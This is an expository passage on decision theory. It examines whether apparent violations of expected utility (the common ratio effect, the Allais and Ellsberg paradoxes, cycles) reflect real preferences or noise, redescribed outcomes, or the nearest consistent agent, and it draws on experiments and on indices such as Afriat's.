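Suppose he picks the wrong option 10 per cent of the time in the original pair, and 40 per cent of the time in the scaled-down pair, where the gap is only a quarter as large. If the errors are independent, he makes each combination of choices this often:

| | Safer when scaled down | Riskier when scaled down |
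|---|---|---|
| Safer in the original | 54% | 36% |
| Riskier in the original | 6% | 4% |

Sam makes the choices typical of the common ratio effect 36 per cent of the time and the opposite reversal only 6 per cent of the time. An interpreter who looked only at this difference would attribute to Sam a special liking for certainty that he doesn't have.

Whether noise can imitate a violation depends on where it enters. Sam's errors came from noise in his assessment of each option. Suppose instead that his utilities for money fluctuate, and that he always maximises expected utility using his utilities at that moment. He takes the certain $3,000 whenever u($3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u($4,000). He takes the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 whenever 0.25 × u($3,000) is greater than 0.2 × u($4,000), which is the same condition. He should then choose the safer option equally often in both pairs, so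 a difference in frequency would count against expected utility.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid think fluctuating utilities are the better model of a variable expected utility maximiser. If independent noise affects each option separately, the agent's preferences at any given moment almost certainly violate independence, and he may choose dominated options. That is a fair objection to calling such an agent an expected utility maximiser. But an interpreter might still want to know whether Sam's noisy assessments obscure stable underlying utilities. People make more errors on close comparisons, which suggests that this kind of noise exists.

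### Comparing majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a test that gives the right answer for both kinds of noise, as long as the errors meet some fairly weak conditions. The interpreter takes an agent to prefer whichever option she chooses more than half the time, and finds a violation only if her majority choice reverses. Sam passes because he still chooses the safer option 60 per cent of the time in the scaled-down pair. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects fail as a group because their majority choice does reverse.

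The two standards give very different results. In 79 per cent of 143 earlier experimental designs, Echenique and Tserenjigmid found a lower share of safer choices in the scaled-down pair. The majority choice reversed in the direction of the common ratio effect in only 41 per cent of the designs, and in the opposite direction in 7 per cent. Many of the apparent violations could therefore be noise of Sam's kind, but a substantial number meet the stricter standard.

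Most of these figures describe groups, and a group's majority choice can reverse between the two pairs even if no member's preference does. Suppose two thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both pairs. They always choose it in the original pair, but find the scaled-down pair so difficult that they choose it only half the time. The remaining third prefer the riskier option in both pairs and never make a mistake. Then two thirds of the group choose the safer option in the original pair, but only one third do in the scaled-down pair.

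Allowing for this much noise makes it hard to reject expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated choices by agents who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's theory that people distort probabilities when they weigh outcomes. A criterion that allowed for such mixtures of people rejected expected utility in only 3 of 10,000 simulations, while comparing majorities rejected it in 9,727.

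Kahneman and Tversky's percentages are difficult to explain as noise. Suppose every subject satisfies expected utility, and so prefers the safer option in both pairs or the riskier option in both. Suppose also that nobody errs more than half the time on either pair, and that everyone errs at least as often on the scaled-down pair. The share choosing the safer option fell from 80 per cent on the original pair to 35 per cent on the scaled-down pair. Under these assumptions, the fall of 45 points must come from people who prefer the safer option but mistakenly take the riskier one. Each of them does so at most half the time, so they must make up at least 90 per cent of the group. But then they would choose the safer option at least half the time, so its share would be at least 45 per cent. Sampling error aside, some subjects must have violated expected utility or made errors of a different kind.

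### Asking for valuations

An interpreter can also ask people to name the amount of money that would make them indifferent between two options. Christina McGranaghan and four co-authors did this with 900 participants in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024). With Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, someone would first name the certain sum that is as good to her as an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. She would then name the prize for which a 25 per cent chance is as good to her as a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. An expected utility maximiser would name the same amount both times.

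The experiment gave no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. The same participants also made paired choices, which the researchers used to show how noise can produce the common ratio effect in people without that preference.

Valuations have problems too. Suppose a woman's utility for money is its square root, and a certain bet gives her an expected utility of 10, so it is worth £100 to her. Noise adds 2 to this utility or subtracts 2 from it, with equal chances, so she states either £144 or £64, an average of £104. In the scaled-down task, the utilities are a quarter as large but the noise is unchanged, so it affects her answer as much as an error of 8 would in the original task. She now states either £324 or £4, an average of £164. Someone who compared the averages would find a common ratio effect, even though she maximises expected utility apart from the noise.

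Echenique and Tserenjigmid generalise this result. They prove that an expected utility maximiser can produce any pair of positive average valuations, given the right curvature of the utility function and the right amount of noise. The interpreter can avoid the distortion from curved utilities by counting how often one valuation exceeds the other instead of comparing averages, but the count can still mislead if the errors in the two tasks are correlated. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that studies of preference reversal typically find that valuations are biased relative to choices. The 2024 results are good evidence that choice experiments had exaggerated the common ratio effect, but they don't show that nobody has the underlying preferences.

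### Repeating the choices

To learn about one person, an interpreter needs her to make the same choices many times. In 1969 Tversky had people choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles, and treated cycles in their majority choices as evidence of intransitive preferences. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected that someone whose ranking is transitive on every occasion can still produce such a cycle if the ranking changes between occasions.

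Suppose Ruth has one of three rankings, each on a third of the days:

- Rome, Oslo, Lima
- Oslo, Lima, Rome
- Lima, Rome, Oslo

Suppose Ruth's ranking of Rome, Oslo and Lima changes over time but is always transitive. She might still choose Rome over Oslo, Oslo over Lima, and Lima over Rome two thirds of the time each, so that her majority choices form a cycle. Adding the three frequencies together is a better test than looking at majority choices. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in the cycle, so no mixture of transitive rankings can give a total above 2. Ruth's total is exactly 2. If she had made each choice 80 per cent of the time, the total would have been 2.4, and changing rankings alone could not have explained it. Regenwetter and his colleagues found that people's choices mostly fitted changing but transitive preferences.

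Response times can give more information. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues timed 115 students at the University of Zurich as they chose one lottery from each of 18 pairs, 11 times per pair. One pair offered 16 Swiss francs for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 21, and its scaled-down version offered a 25 per cent chance of 16 or a 20 per cent chance of 21.

A majority alone doesn't reveal which option someone prefers, because the noise may be lopsided. Small errors in favour of x could be common and large errors in favour of y rare, so that she usually chooses x even though y has the higher utility. Response times help because people decide faster when one option seems much better to them at that moment. Let p(x) be the share of trials in which she chooses x, and let F(x, t) be the share of those choices that she makes by time t, with p(y) and F(y, t) defined in the same way. The data reveal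 a preference for x if, for every t,

p(x) × F(x, t) ≥ p(y) × F(y, t),

and the preference is strict if the inequality is strict for some t. Each side is the share of all trials in which she has already chosen that option by time t. If x is ahead at every speed, then large momentary advantages for x are at least as common as equally large ones for y, and so are smaller advantages. On average x must therefore seem at least as good as y. Since the method assumes that noise averages out to zero, x really does have at least as high a utility.

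The condition was met in almost 90 per cent of cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found common ratio and Allais reversals quite often among the preferences the method revealed, and concluded that expected utility with added noise could not explain them. They also report that earlier work with the same method found intransitive preferences in risky choice. When the condition fails, the interpreter learns nothing, so the method gives only a minimum number of violations. It also assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. This is well established, but someone might answer quickly because she is bored, and the interpreter could then infer little about her preferences from her speed.

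### Changing the prizes and chances

A person can really violate the axioms in some choices without violating them in general. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". Experimenters were more likely to find it when the payoffs were large and hypothetical, when the middle prize was close to the top one, and when they listed each lottery's prizes with their probabilities instead of presenting it as a lottery whose prizes were other lotteries.

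McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, searched more widely, collecting valuations from 2,102 people across 20 combinations of probabilities. They found both the common ratio effect and the Allais pattern close to the classic problems. But over much of the rest of the range, the common ratio effect was modest and the Allais pattern was clearly reversed.

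They also found that people tended to value mixtures of options more highly than expected utility allows. In one example, the options are $27 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of $35, and the mixture gives a 90 per cent chance of $27 and a 9 per cent chance of $35. The expected utility of the mixture must lie between those of the other two options.

The averages hide large differences between people. Even the most common combination of results, a common ratio effect with a reversed Allais pattern and a liking for mixtures, appeared in only 15 per cent of individual observations. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in valuations came from differences in preferences and the rest from noise.

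An interpreter who has seen Ann prefer A to B and D to C therefore can't conclude that she overvalues certainty in general. But even if she satisfies expected utility in most other problems, her Allais choices may not have been mistakes. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated what one prospect theory agent, with no noise, would choose for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The agent showed the common ratio effect in only 383 of them, or 10.5 per cent, because in most problems one option was clearly better. An interpreter who tested such an agent on arbitrary gambles would usually miss the violation.

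### Asking whether people stand by their choices

Savage once made Allais's choices, but he later reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error". In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people would do the same. They count a violation as a mistake if the person would give it up after understanding the axiom and what her choices imply.

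Their 110 subjects first saw a set of abstract rules, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. For each rule, a subject decided whether to let it make a choice for her or to choose for herself, knowing that either decision could affect her pay. The rules included six axioms and the opposite of each. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that if you choose A over B and B over C, you get C over A. Subjects accepted the axioms about 85 per cent of the time and their opposites only about 10 per cent of the time, so they were not just agreeing to whatever the experimenters proposed.

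Subjects then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked as likely to produce violations. Finally, each subject saw the rules she had accepted next to the choices that broke them. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The table shows what subjects did, as percentages of violations. The small remainder is cases where subjects changed their choices but still broke the rule, or changed their choices and also dropped the rule.

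| Axiom | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice when asked again | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Removing an unchosen option changes nothing | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Replacing a shared part of two lotteries changes nothing | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Independence | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
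| All six | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |

Subjects mostly treated their cycles as mistakes. The results for independence are much less clear, since people left almost half of these conflicts unresolved. Dominance was the most popular axiom, with 90 per cent of subjects accepting it, yet people corrected a smaller share of its violations than of any other axiom's. It is hard to believe that they still preferred dominated lotteries on reflection. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people corrected violations least often for the three axioms that involve mixing lotteries, and that subjects may not have understood how these axioms applied to their choices. Leaving a conflict in place is therefore weak evidence that someone endorses the violation.

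Subjects' revising their choices to fit an axiom can also be weak evidence that the original choices were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the independence part of the experiment online with 500 people. Subjects who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31 per cent of violations, but those who had accepted its opposite changed their choices to fit that rule at the same rate. Some subjects were probably just deferring to a rule on the screen. Subjects with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices than to drop independence, while those with higher scores did each about equally often.

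*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 on whether violations are mistakes, and says the methods involve some sort of "education" or "preaching". A person who changes her answer after a lesson may have discovered what she preferred all along, or the lesson may have given her a new preference.

### What the tests can tell an interpreter about Ann

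Suppose the interpreter has seen Ann choose A over B once and D over C once. The interpreter can't tell from the published rates whether she has these preferences, since the rates mostly describe groups. A valuation experiment could show how strongly her two answers conflict, but her valuations might not match her choices. The interpreter would learn most by having her make both choices many times, mixed in with other questions. If she chooses A and D only slightly more than half the time, lopsided noise could still be the cause. If she also meets the response-time condition for both choices, the interpreter has good reason to think that she prefers A to B and D to C. Varying the prizes would then show how far the violation extends.

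The interpreter could also show Ann that her preferences conflict with independence. This tests something different, because she might give up even a stable preference on reflection. If she chooses A and D every time for a week and then switches from D to C when she sees the proof, her preferences really did violate independence during that week, though they no longer do. Her new preferences might satisfy all the axioms, but, as with Ruth at midnight, they would reveal her earlier utilities only if seeing the proof had not changed how much she wanted the money.

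## Redescribing the outcomes so that the axioms hold

Suppose Ann chooses A over B and D over C every time the interpreter asks, and stands by both choices when she sees that they conflict with independence. The interpreter may still have described the outcomes too coarsely. If Ann sees winning nothing in B and winning nothing in D as different outcomes, her preferences may satisfy the axioms.

### Maurice's cycle

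Buchak discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because Rome bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he doesn't want to be cowardly.

No utilities for Rome, home and mountaineering fit this cycle. But if staying at home seems cowardly to Maurice only when he could have gone mountaineering, he is choosing among four outcomes, and these utilities fit all three choices:

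| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

Broome generalises this into a defence of transitivity, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. He argues that an option's description should include any effect the alternatives have on how the agent sees it, and that alternatives with no such effect shouldn't change how desirable the option is.

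### How bad the regret must be

Ann might feel much worse about winning nothing if she had refused a certain million. Let that outcome have a utility of −d, and keep u($0) = 0 for winning nothing otherwise, u($1m) = 1 and u($5m) = x. The expected utility of B is now 0.89 + 0.10x − 0.01d, so Ann prefers A if

1 > 0.89 + 0.10x − 0.01d, or d > 10x − 11.

She doesn't give up a certain million by choosing D, so preferring D to C still requires only that x > 1.1. If x = 1.2, her choices fit expected utility when d is greater than 1. If x = 2, d must be greater than 9. The gap between nothing and a million is 1 on this scale, so the regret would then have to be more than nine times as bad as winning a million is good. An interpreter who says "she would regret it" is therefore making a claim about how strong her regret would be, which the interpreter can check.

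The interpreter can work out x, the utility of $5m, from choices with no certain prize. If $1m has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, and Ann is indifferent between an 11 per cent chance of $1m and a 5.5 per cent chance of $5m, then x = 2. Suppose she is also indifferent between $1m for certain and a gamble on $5m with a 5 per cent chance of paying nothing. Then 0.95 × 2 − 0.05d = 1, so d, the disutility of her regret if she gets nothing, is 18. The interpreter can use this figure to predict other choices. If a smaller prize has a utility of 1.5, she should give up the certain million for a gamble on that prize only if the chance of nothing is below about 2.6 per cent. If she accepts a 10 per cent chance, a fixed disutility of regret doesn't explain her choices.

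A different test uses the fact that nobody regrets refusing an offer they never had. If someone gave Ann B, it would be worth 0.89 + 0.10x to her, which is more than 1 whenever x > 1.1. If she could choose between A and B, she would take A, which is worth 1. The regret explanation therefore implies that Ann would rather learn that she had been given B than learn that she could choose. The interpreter has to ask what she would rather learn, because picking B herself would mean refusing the million. Sarver's *Anticipating Regret* measures regret from preferences between menus of options. In this model, regret is proportional to the gap in utility between the best option on the menu and the one chosen, so adding an option can make a menu worse.

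### Applying the feature everywhere

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that the usual redescription of Allais's problem is incomplete. If Ann takes A and ticket 7 comes up, she wins $1m when she could have won $5m, and she might regret that too. If this regret lowers her utility by 0.5 on each of tickets 2 to 11, the expected utility of A is only 0.95. With x = 2, her regret at winning nothing after taking B must then exceed 14, instead of 9, for her to prefer A.

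They also point out a more serious problem. Most formal theories of regret compare what the agent got with what the other option would have paid in the same state. On ticket 1, D pays nothing and C would have paid $1m, just as B pays nothing and A would have paid $1m. Ann should then feel the same regret in both cases, so her choices conflict as before. One well-known regret theory does reproduce Allais's pattern, but only by assuming that separate draws settle the two options. If a single draw settles both, Ann's regret has to depend on having refused a *certain* million, which is more unusual than regret at having missed a million.

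Maurice's case has the same difficulty. If turning down the mountains is cowardly, it should be cowardly to turn them down for Rome as well. Let c be the cost of cowardice. His choices then require

u(Rome) − c > u(mountaineering) > u(home) − c,

so u(Rome) > u(home), but he prefers home to Rome. The redescription works only if going to Rome seems less cowardly to him than staying at home, perhaps because a trip gives him an excuse. That is quite possible, but the interpreter should ask him.

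Disappointment explains Ann's choices better than regret does. Baccelli and Mongin use a theory by the decision theorist David Bell, in which people compare what they win with the average value of the gamble they chose. B is worth $1.39m on average and D is worth $0.5m, so winning nothing is more disappointing in B. Unlike regret, Ann would feel this disappointment even if someone had assigned her B. Her preferences between menus could therefore help the interpreter distinguish disappointment from regret.

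Baccelli and Mongin reply that a theory of disappointment gives up the sure-thing principle, because how Ann feels about one ticket depends on what the others would have paid. Their objection matters if the aim is to defend the principle as a norm for gambles on money, and they limit their argument to norms. An interpreter, however, only needs to correctly describe what Ann wants.

### Chances as outcomes

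Redescription can also recover credences. Leo has Ellsberg's preferences, for red over black and for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", but his urn holds only three balls, one of them red. Suppose he cares about his chance of winning given what the urn contains, and the interpreter treats those chances as the outcomes:

| Contents of the urn | Leo's credence | Red | Black | Black or yellow | Red or yellow |
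|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One red, two black | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One red, two yellow | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

If chances of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for him, the four bets have expected utilities of 0.5, 0.45, 0.8 and 0.775. His preferences now satisfy the axioms, and his credences in red and black are both 1/3. He dislikes not knowing his chances, but his beliefs obey the laws of probability.

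Baccelli and Mongin consider this type of solution the most successful of those they examine, because it connects with developed theories that imply Ellsberg's pattern for suitable values. But those theories apply expected utility separately to the contents of the urn and to the draw, not jointly, so they change the decision rule as well as the description.

### The trivialisation objection

If an interpreter may divide outcomes without limit, they can describe every outcome as including the alternative that the agent turned down. No outcome then appears in two different pairwise choices, so no two choices can conflict. Ruth's cycle among Rome, Oslo and Lima would disappear even if she had misread the price of the Lima trip. Broome himself saw that redescription could make the axioms vacuous, as Filipović notes in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Howard Raiffa,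 an American decision theorist, complained that under the regret solution to Allais's problem, "no longer is zero the same as zero".

Buchak gives two reasons why an interpreter shouldn't welcome a guarantee that everyone maximises expected utility, though some philosophers might. The interpreter could no longer distinguish someone who tries to maximise expected utility and fails from someone who is trying to do something else. The attribution would also be uninformative, because many incompatible sets of credences and utilities would fit the same choices.

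If the interpreter may assign different utilities to £100 won on a wet day and £100 won on a dry day, Ruth's bets on the weather no longer determine her credence in rain. The interpreter could replace her credence of 0.75 with one of 0.5, set the utility of the wet-day prize at 1.5 and that of the dry-day prize at 0.5, and still reproduce her bets exactly.

Baccelli and Mongin raise a further complaint about triviality. Once the two ways of winning nothing are different outcomes, the sure-thing principle no longer applies to Ann's pair of choices, so it permits them without explaining them. Baccelli and Mongin would like the principle to imply the puzzling preference. But an attribution contains more than the axioms, and if the interpreter has measured x as 2 and d as 18 from other choices, expected utility does imply that Ann prefers A to B.

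### Three limits on redescription

Buchak compares three rules for deciding when two outcomes are different.

Under Broome's rule, two outcomes are different exactly when something that distinguishes them would justify a preference between them. Maurice's two ways of staying at home then count as different only if it is rational to care about cowardice. This prevents an interpreter from inventing distinctions at will, but it can give the wrong result in both directions. The rule may count a distinction that played no part in the person's choice. The philosopher James Dreier objects that an interpreter can invent an unusual preference that would excuse the agent, but the agent may not have it. The rule may also ignore a distinction that the person did act on, if it is not rational to care about it.

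The agent may also care about a difference that doesn't justify a preference. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, imagines someone who irrationally prefers one of two outcomes and would pay to get it. Broome's rule gives the outcomes the same utility, so this person seems to violate expected utility theory by paying. Schwarz replies that the person is doing what she should, given what she wants, and that her desire is at fault. This seems right for an interpreter, who needs to find out what people desire even when those desires are silly.

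Dreier's own rule treats two outcomes as different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. This allows silly desires and excludes invented ones, but the interpreter has to discover the preference. Maurice can never choose between staying at home having turned down Rome and staying at home having turned down mountaineering. If the interpreter fills in that preference to make the axioms hold, the rule excludes nothing. Dreier suggests asking the agent. Baccelli and Mongin think this could work in simple cases, but doubt that someone in Ann's position could say whether she divides the outcomes as the theorist does. She may say that she would regret choosing B, but regret could affect her preferences in several ways.

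Under the philosopher Philip Pettit's rule, outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this adds much to Dreier's rule, since these properties are the agent's reasons for her preferences. But an interpreter who follows Pettit's rule is encouraged to look for a property that appears in many choices. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes the medium-sized slice of cake when there are three, but the smaller slice when the largest has gone. An interpreter could treat the medium-sized slice as a different outcome in each case, but would learn nothing more by doing so. An interpreter who supposes that the guest wants to avoid taking the largest slice on the plate can also predict what she will do with four slices.

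Pettit's rule requires evidence of what the agent cares about that is independent of her preferences between outcomes, as Thoma points out in her survey of decision theory. A realist can look for such evidence, but a constructivist who defines all desires by preferences can't use the rule.

### Acts that nobody could offer

Dividing outcomes makes it harder to meet Savage's requirement of a full range of acts, which *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls the rectangular field assumption. Allais's three groups of tickets and three prizes give 27 acts. Adding "nothing, having refused a certain million" as a fourth outcome raises the number to 64.

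Eighteen of these acts contain both ways of winning nothing. One of them would pay $1m on ticket 1, "nothing, having refused a certain million" on tickets 2 to 11, and "nothing, having refused no such offer" on the rest. But whether Ann refused a certain million is settled before the draw, so it can't depend on the ticket. Another 19 acts contain the new way of winning nothing but not the old one, so they make sense only when a certain million is also on offer. Savage also needs an act that yields "nothing, having refused a certain million" in every state, and Ann must be able to compare it with acts from choices in which nobody offered her a certain million.

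An interpreter could invent preferences over the impossible acts, but the theorem's unique answer would then depend partly on those inventions. Jeffrey's theory needs fewer acts, but its theorem has a weaker uniqueness result. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, note that Bradley uses Jeffrey's theory throughout his book and largely endorses redescription. An interpreter could also do without a theorem for the whole domain. The calculation that gave d = 18 used only choices that someone could offer Ann, although it assumed that the million and the five million were worth the same to her in each choice.

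### Utility as what is left over

Meacham and Weisberg object that redescription changes what utility means. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. An interpreter could say that these people enjoy a good bargain, and that someone who gives in to temptation has briefly changed what she wants. But if utility includes every impulse, bias and habit that affects choice, it becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". Psychologists and ordinary people instead explain some choices by what interfered with the person's desires.

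Schwarz gives the best defence of redescription against this charge. He accepts that any behaviour can fit expected utility theory, and thinks the theory should allow this, because someone's only goal could be to behave in exactly that way. On his view, utility covers everything an agent ultimately cares about. Describing outcomes in terms of money isn't correct by default, so an interpreter who mentions fairness or regret isn't tampering with a neutral starting point.

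This is a good defence of expected utility as a general account of how goals and beliefs relate to action. But it doesn't identify a person's goals, and if every pattern of choice fits, the fit is no evidence for any particular goals. To answer Meacham and Weisberg, the interpreter needs to show that the extra desire explains something besides the violation. A shopper who loves bargains should be pleased with the cheap groceries and still make the trip after noticing that she would save the same $10 on the computer. If noticing this changes her mind, she probably misjudged the value of the trip.

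### When to redescribe

An interpreter has good reason to redescribe the outcomes when these conditions hold:

- Something other than the violation shows that the agent cares about the difference, such as what she says, how she reacts afterwards or what she chooses elsewhere.
- The interpreter applies the difference wherever it occurs, including where it makes the preferences harder to fit.
- If the explanation depends on how much the difference matters, some choices fix the amount and other choices test it.
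- The change is in what the agent wants and not in what she believes. In another of Sen's examples, a guest would accept an invitation to tea, but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The second offer has told her something about the host, so the interpreter should revise her credences before adding a new desire.

Maurice could meet these conditions fairly easily if he can explain why Rome is a respectable alternative to the mountains. Ann's case is harder. If she would rather choose between A and B than have someone assign her B, the interpreter should reject the regret explanation. She might instead fear disappointment, or she might give extra weight to the worst outcomes, a weighting that risk-weighted utility theory treats as part of her decision rule.

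## Fitting the nearest consistent agent

If no redescription makes a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, the interpreter can treat the violation as a small departure from consistency. They look for an imaginary agent who satisfies the axioms and whose preferences are closest to the person's, and attribute that agent's credences and utilities to the person. For example, no probability function fits all 496 of Ines's comparisons, but one fits 495 of them, and the interpreter could treat that function as her credences.

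To apply this method, the interpreter has to choose a measure of closeness. Economists have proposed several, and two reasonable ones can lead to quite different attributions.

### Counting reversals

Ruth prefers Rome to Oslo, Oslo to Lima, and Lima to Rome. The interpreter can remove the cycle by reversing any one of these preferences:

| Preference reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Lima over Rome | Rome, Oslo, Lima |
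| Oslo over Lima | Lima, Rome, Oslo |
| Rome over Oslo | Oslo, Lima, Rome |

Each ranking is one reversal away from Ruth's preferences, yet Rome comes first in one, second in another and last in the third. If the interpreter knows nothing else about Ruth, the nearest consistent agent could have any of the three holidays as her favourite. Elliott thinks that someone who preferred three things in a circle and was indifferent to everything else would plausibly have no overall utilities for them, though she might have utilities that depend on which options she is comparing. If so, an interpreter who chose one of the three rankings at random would give Ruth a favourite she doesn't have.

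Choice frequencies can break the tie. Suppose Ruth faces each pair 100 times. She chooses Rome over Oslo 90 times, Oslo over Lima 80 times and Lima over Rome 55 times. The table shows how many of her choices conflict with each ranking.

| Ranking | Rome or Oslo | Oslo or Lima | Lima or Rome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, Oslo, Lima | 10 | 20 | 55 | 85 |
| Lima, Rome, Oslo | 10 | 80 | 45 | 135 |
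| Oslo, Lima, Rome | 90 | 20 | 45 | 155 |

The other three possible rankings each conflict with at least 145 choices, so the nearest is Rome, Oslo, Lima. Ruth only slightly favours Lima over Rome, so reversing that preference conflicts with the fewest of her choices.

In 1985 the economists Houtman and Maks proposed a measure of this kind, the smallest number of choices that an interpreter would have to discard to make the rest consistent. For Ruth, that number is 85 out of 300.

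The swaps index, which Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester introduced in 2015, also takes account of how bad each choice is. For each possible ranking, the interpreter counts the available options ranked above each chosen one, weights these counts by how often each choice occurs in the data, and adds them up. The interpreter then looks for the ranking with the lowest total (Echenique, Imai and Saito 2021, *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*). When every choice is between two options, the swaps index and the Houtman–Maks count agree, and Ruth's index is 85/300, or about 0.28. They differ when there are more options. If Ruth chose Lima from all three holidays, the ranking Rome, Oslo, Lima would need two swaps to explain her choice. If she chose Oslo, it would need one. The Houtman–Maks method would discard one choice in either case.

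Because the swaps index weights choices by how often they occur, the nearest ranking can depend on how often the interpreter asks each question. Suppose Ruth faces Lima and Rome 1,000 times and still chooses Lima 55 per cent of the time. The ranking Rome, Oslo, Lima now conflicts with 580 choices, while Lima, Rome, Oslo conflicts with 540. Ruth hasn't changed, but the nearest ranking now has Lima at the top. The interpreter can avoid this by giving each pair equal weight, though this too is a decision about what closeness means.

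### Shrinking the budget

In many experiments, people divide a budget between two assets instead of choosing from a short list. Suppose Tess has £100 to spend each day on tickets for the toss of a fair coin. A heads ticket pays £3 if the coin lands heads, and a tails ticket pays £3 if it lands tails.

| | Price of heads | Price of tails | Tess buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 20 heads, 40 tails |
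| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 45 heads, 10 tails |

On Monday, Tess could have bought Tuesday's combination for £65. If she likes having more tickets, her choice implies that she prefers Monday's combination, since she could have had Tuesday's plus £35 worth of extra tickets. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's combination for £80, so by the same reasoning she prefers Tuesday's.

The economist Sydney Afriat proposed measuring this type of conflict by imagining every budget reduced by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. With £80 on Tuesday, Tess could only just have afforded Monday's combination, so choosing the other one would no longer show that she strictly preferred it. Afriat's efficiency index for Tess is therefore 0.80. Someone whose choices are already consistent has an index of 1.

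Afriat's index measures how close someone is to maximising *some* utility function over combinations of tickets. That function doesn't have to be an expected utility. If the interpreter had seen only Monday's purchase, the index would be 1, because there would be no other purchase for it to conflict with. But Tess could have spent £80 that day on 40 heads tickets and 20 tails tickets and had the same even chance of £120 or £60. Nobody who knows that the coin is fair, wants more money and maximises expected utility would pay £20 more for the same gamble.

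In 2020 Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou developed a method for calculating an efficiency index for expected utility. It reduces the infinitely many combinations Tess could have bought to a grid made from zero and the amounts she did buy. For Monday these amounts are 0, 20 and 40, which give nine combinations. The interpreter looks for utilities that make Tess's purchase at least as good as every combination on the grid that she could afford, and strictly better than any that would have cost less than her budget. No utilities do this, because 40 heads and 20 tails has the same expected utility as her purchase and costs less. If the interpreter shrinks the budget to £80, that combination uses all of it and the conflict disappears, so Monday's purchase scores 0.80.

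### Changing the odds

Echenique and colleagues argue that shrinking budgets is the wrong correction for expected utility. What matters is how a person responds to the relative prices of the two assets, and changing the size of her budget doesn't affect those. Suppose Tess is risk averse, so that an extra pound is worth less to her the more money she has. If she maximises expected utility, she should divide her spending so that

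p(heads) × u′(heads) / (p(tails) × u′(tails)) = price of heads / price of tails,

where u′ is the value to her of a little extra money if the coin lands that way. On Monday the right-hand side is 1/2. Since Tess would win less money on heads than on tails, u′(heads) is at least as large as u′(tails). With a fair coin, the left-hand side is therefore at least 1, and the two sides can't be equal.

The equation can hold if Tess treats tails as twice as likely as heads. Echenique and colleagues measure how far the interpreter has to distort the odds to make all the purchases fit. Their measure, e, is the smallest number for which changing the true odds by a factor of at most 1 + e is enough. Monday's purchase requires a factor of 2, so e = 1. A person who fits expected utility exactly has e = 0.

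| Measure | Monday only | Both days |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's index (1 if consistent) | 1 | 0.80 |
| Polisson, Quah and Renou's index (1 if consistent) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| e (0 if consistent) | 1 | 1 |

Tess's e stays at 1 when the interpreter adds Tuesday because 1 is the highest score possible at these prices. One ticket never costs more than twice as much as another, so doubling the odds is always enough. Because the highest possible score depends on the prices, e is hard to compare between experiments that use different ones.

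Echenique and colleagues prove that e would be the same if the interpreter distorted the prices Tess thought she was paying, or let the value of money to her depend on how the coin landed, instead of distorting her beliefs. This is convenient for an economist who only wants to measure consistency, but it is a problem for an interpreter, because the three distortions are different claims about Tess. Her purchases fit equally well whether she thought tails twice as likely, misread the prices, or wanted money twice as much if the coin landed tails.

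### How close people come

Syngjoo Choi and three co-authors used this type of experiment with 1,182 people in the Netherlands and published the results in 2014. Each person divided 25 budgets between two equally likely accounts. Echenique and colleagues analysed these data alongside data from two similar experiments in the United States, which had 1,119 and 1,423 participants. Only five of the 3,724 people made choices that fitted risk-averse expected utility exactly. The mean e in Choi's data was 3.03 and the median was 2.73. The medians in the American experiments were 2.53 and 2.09.

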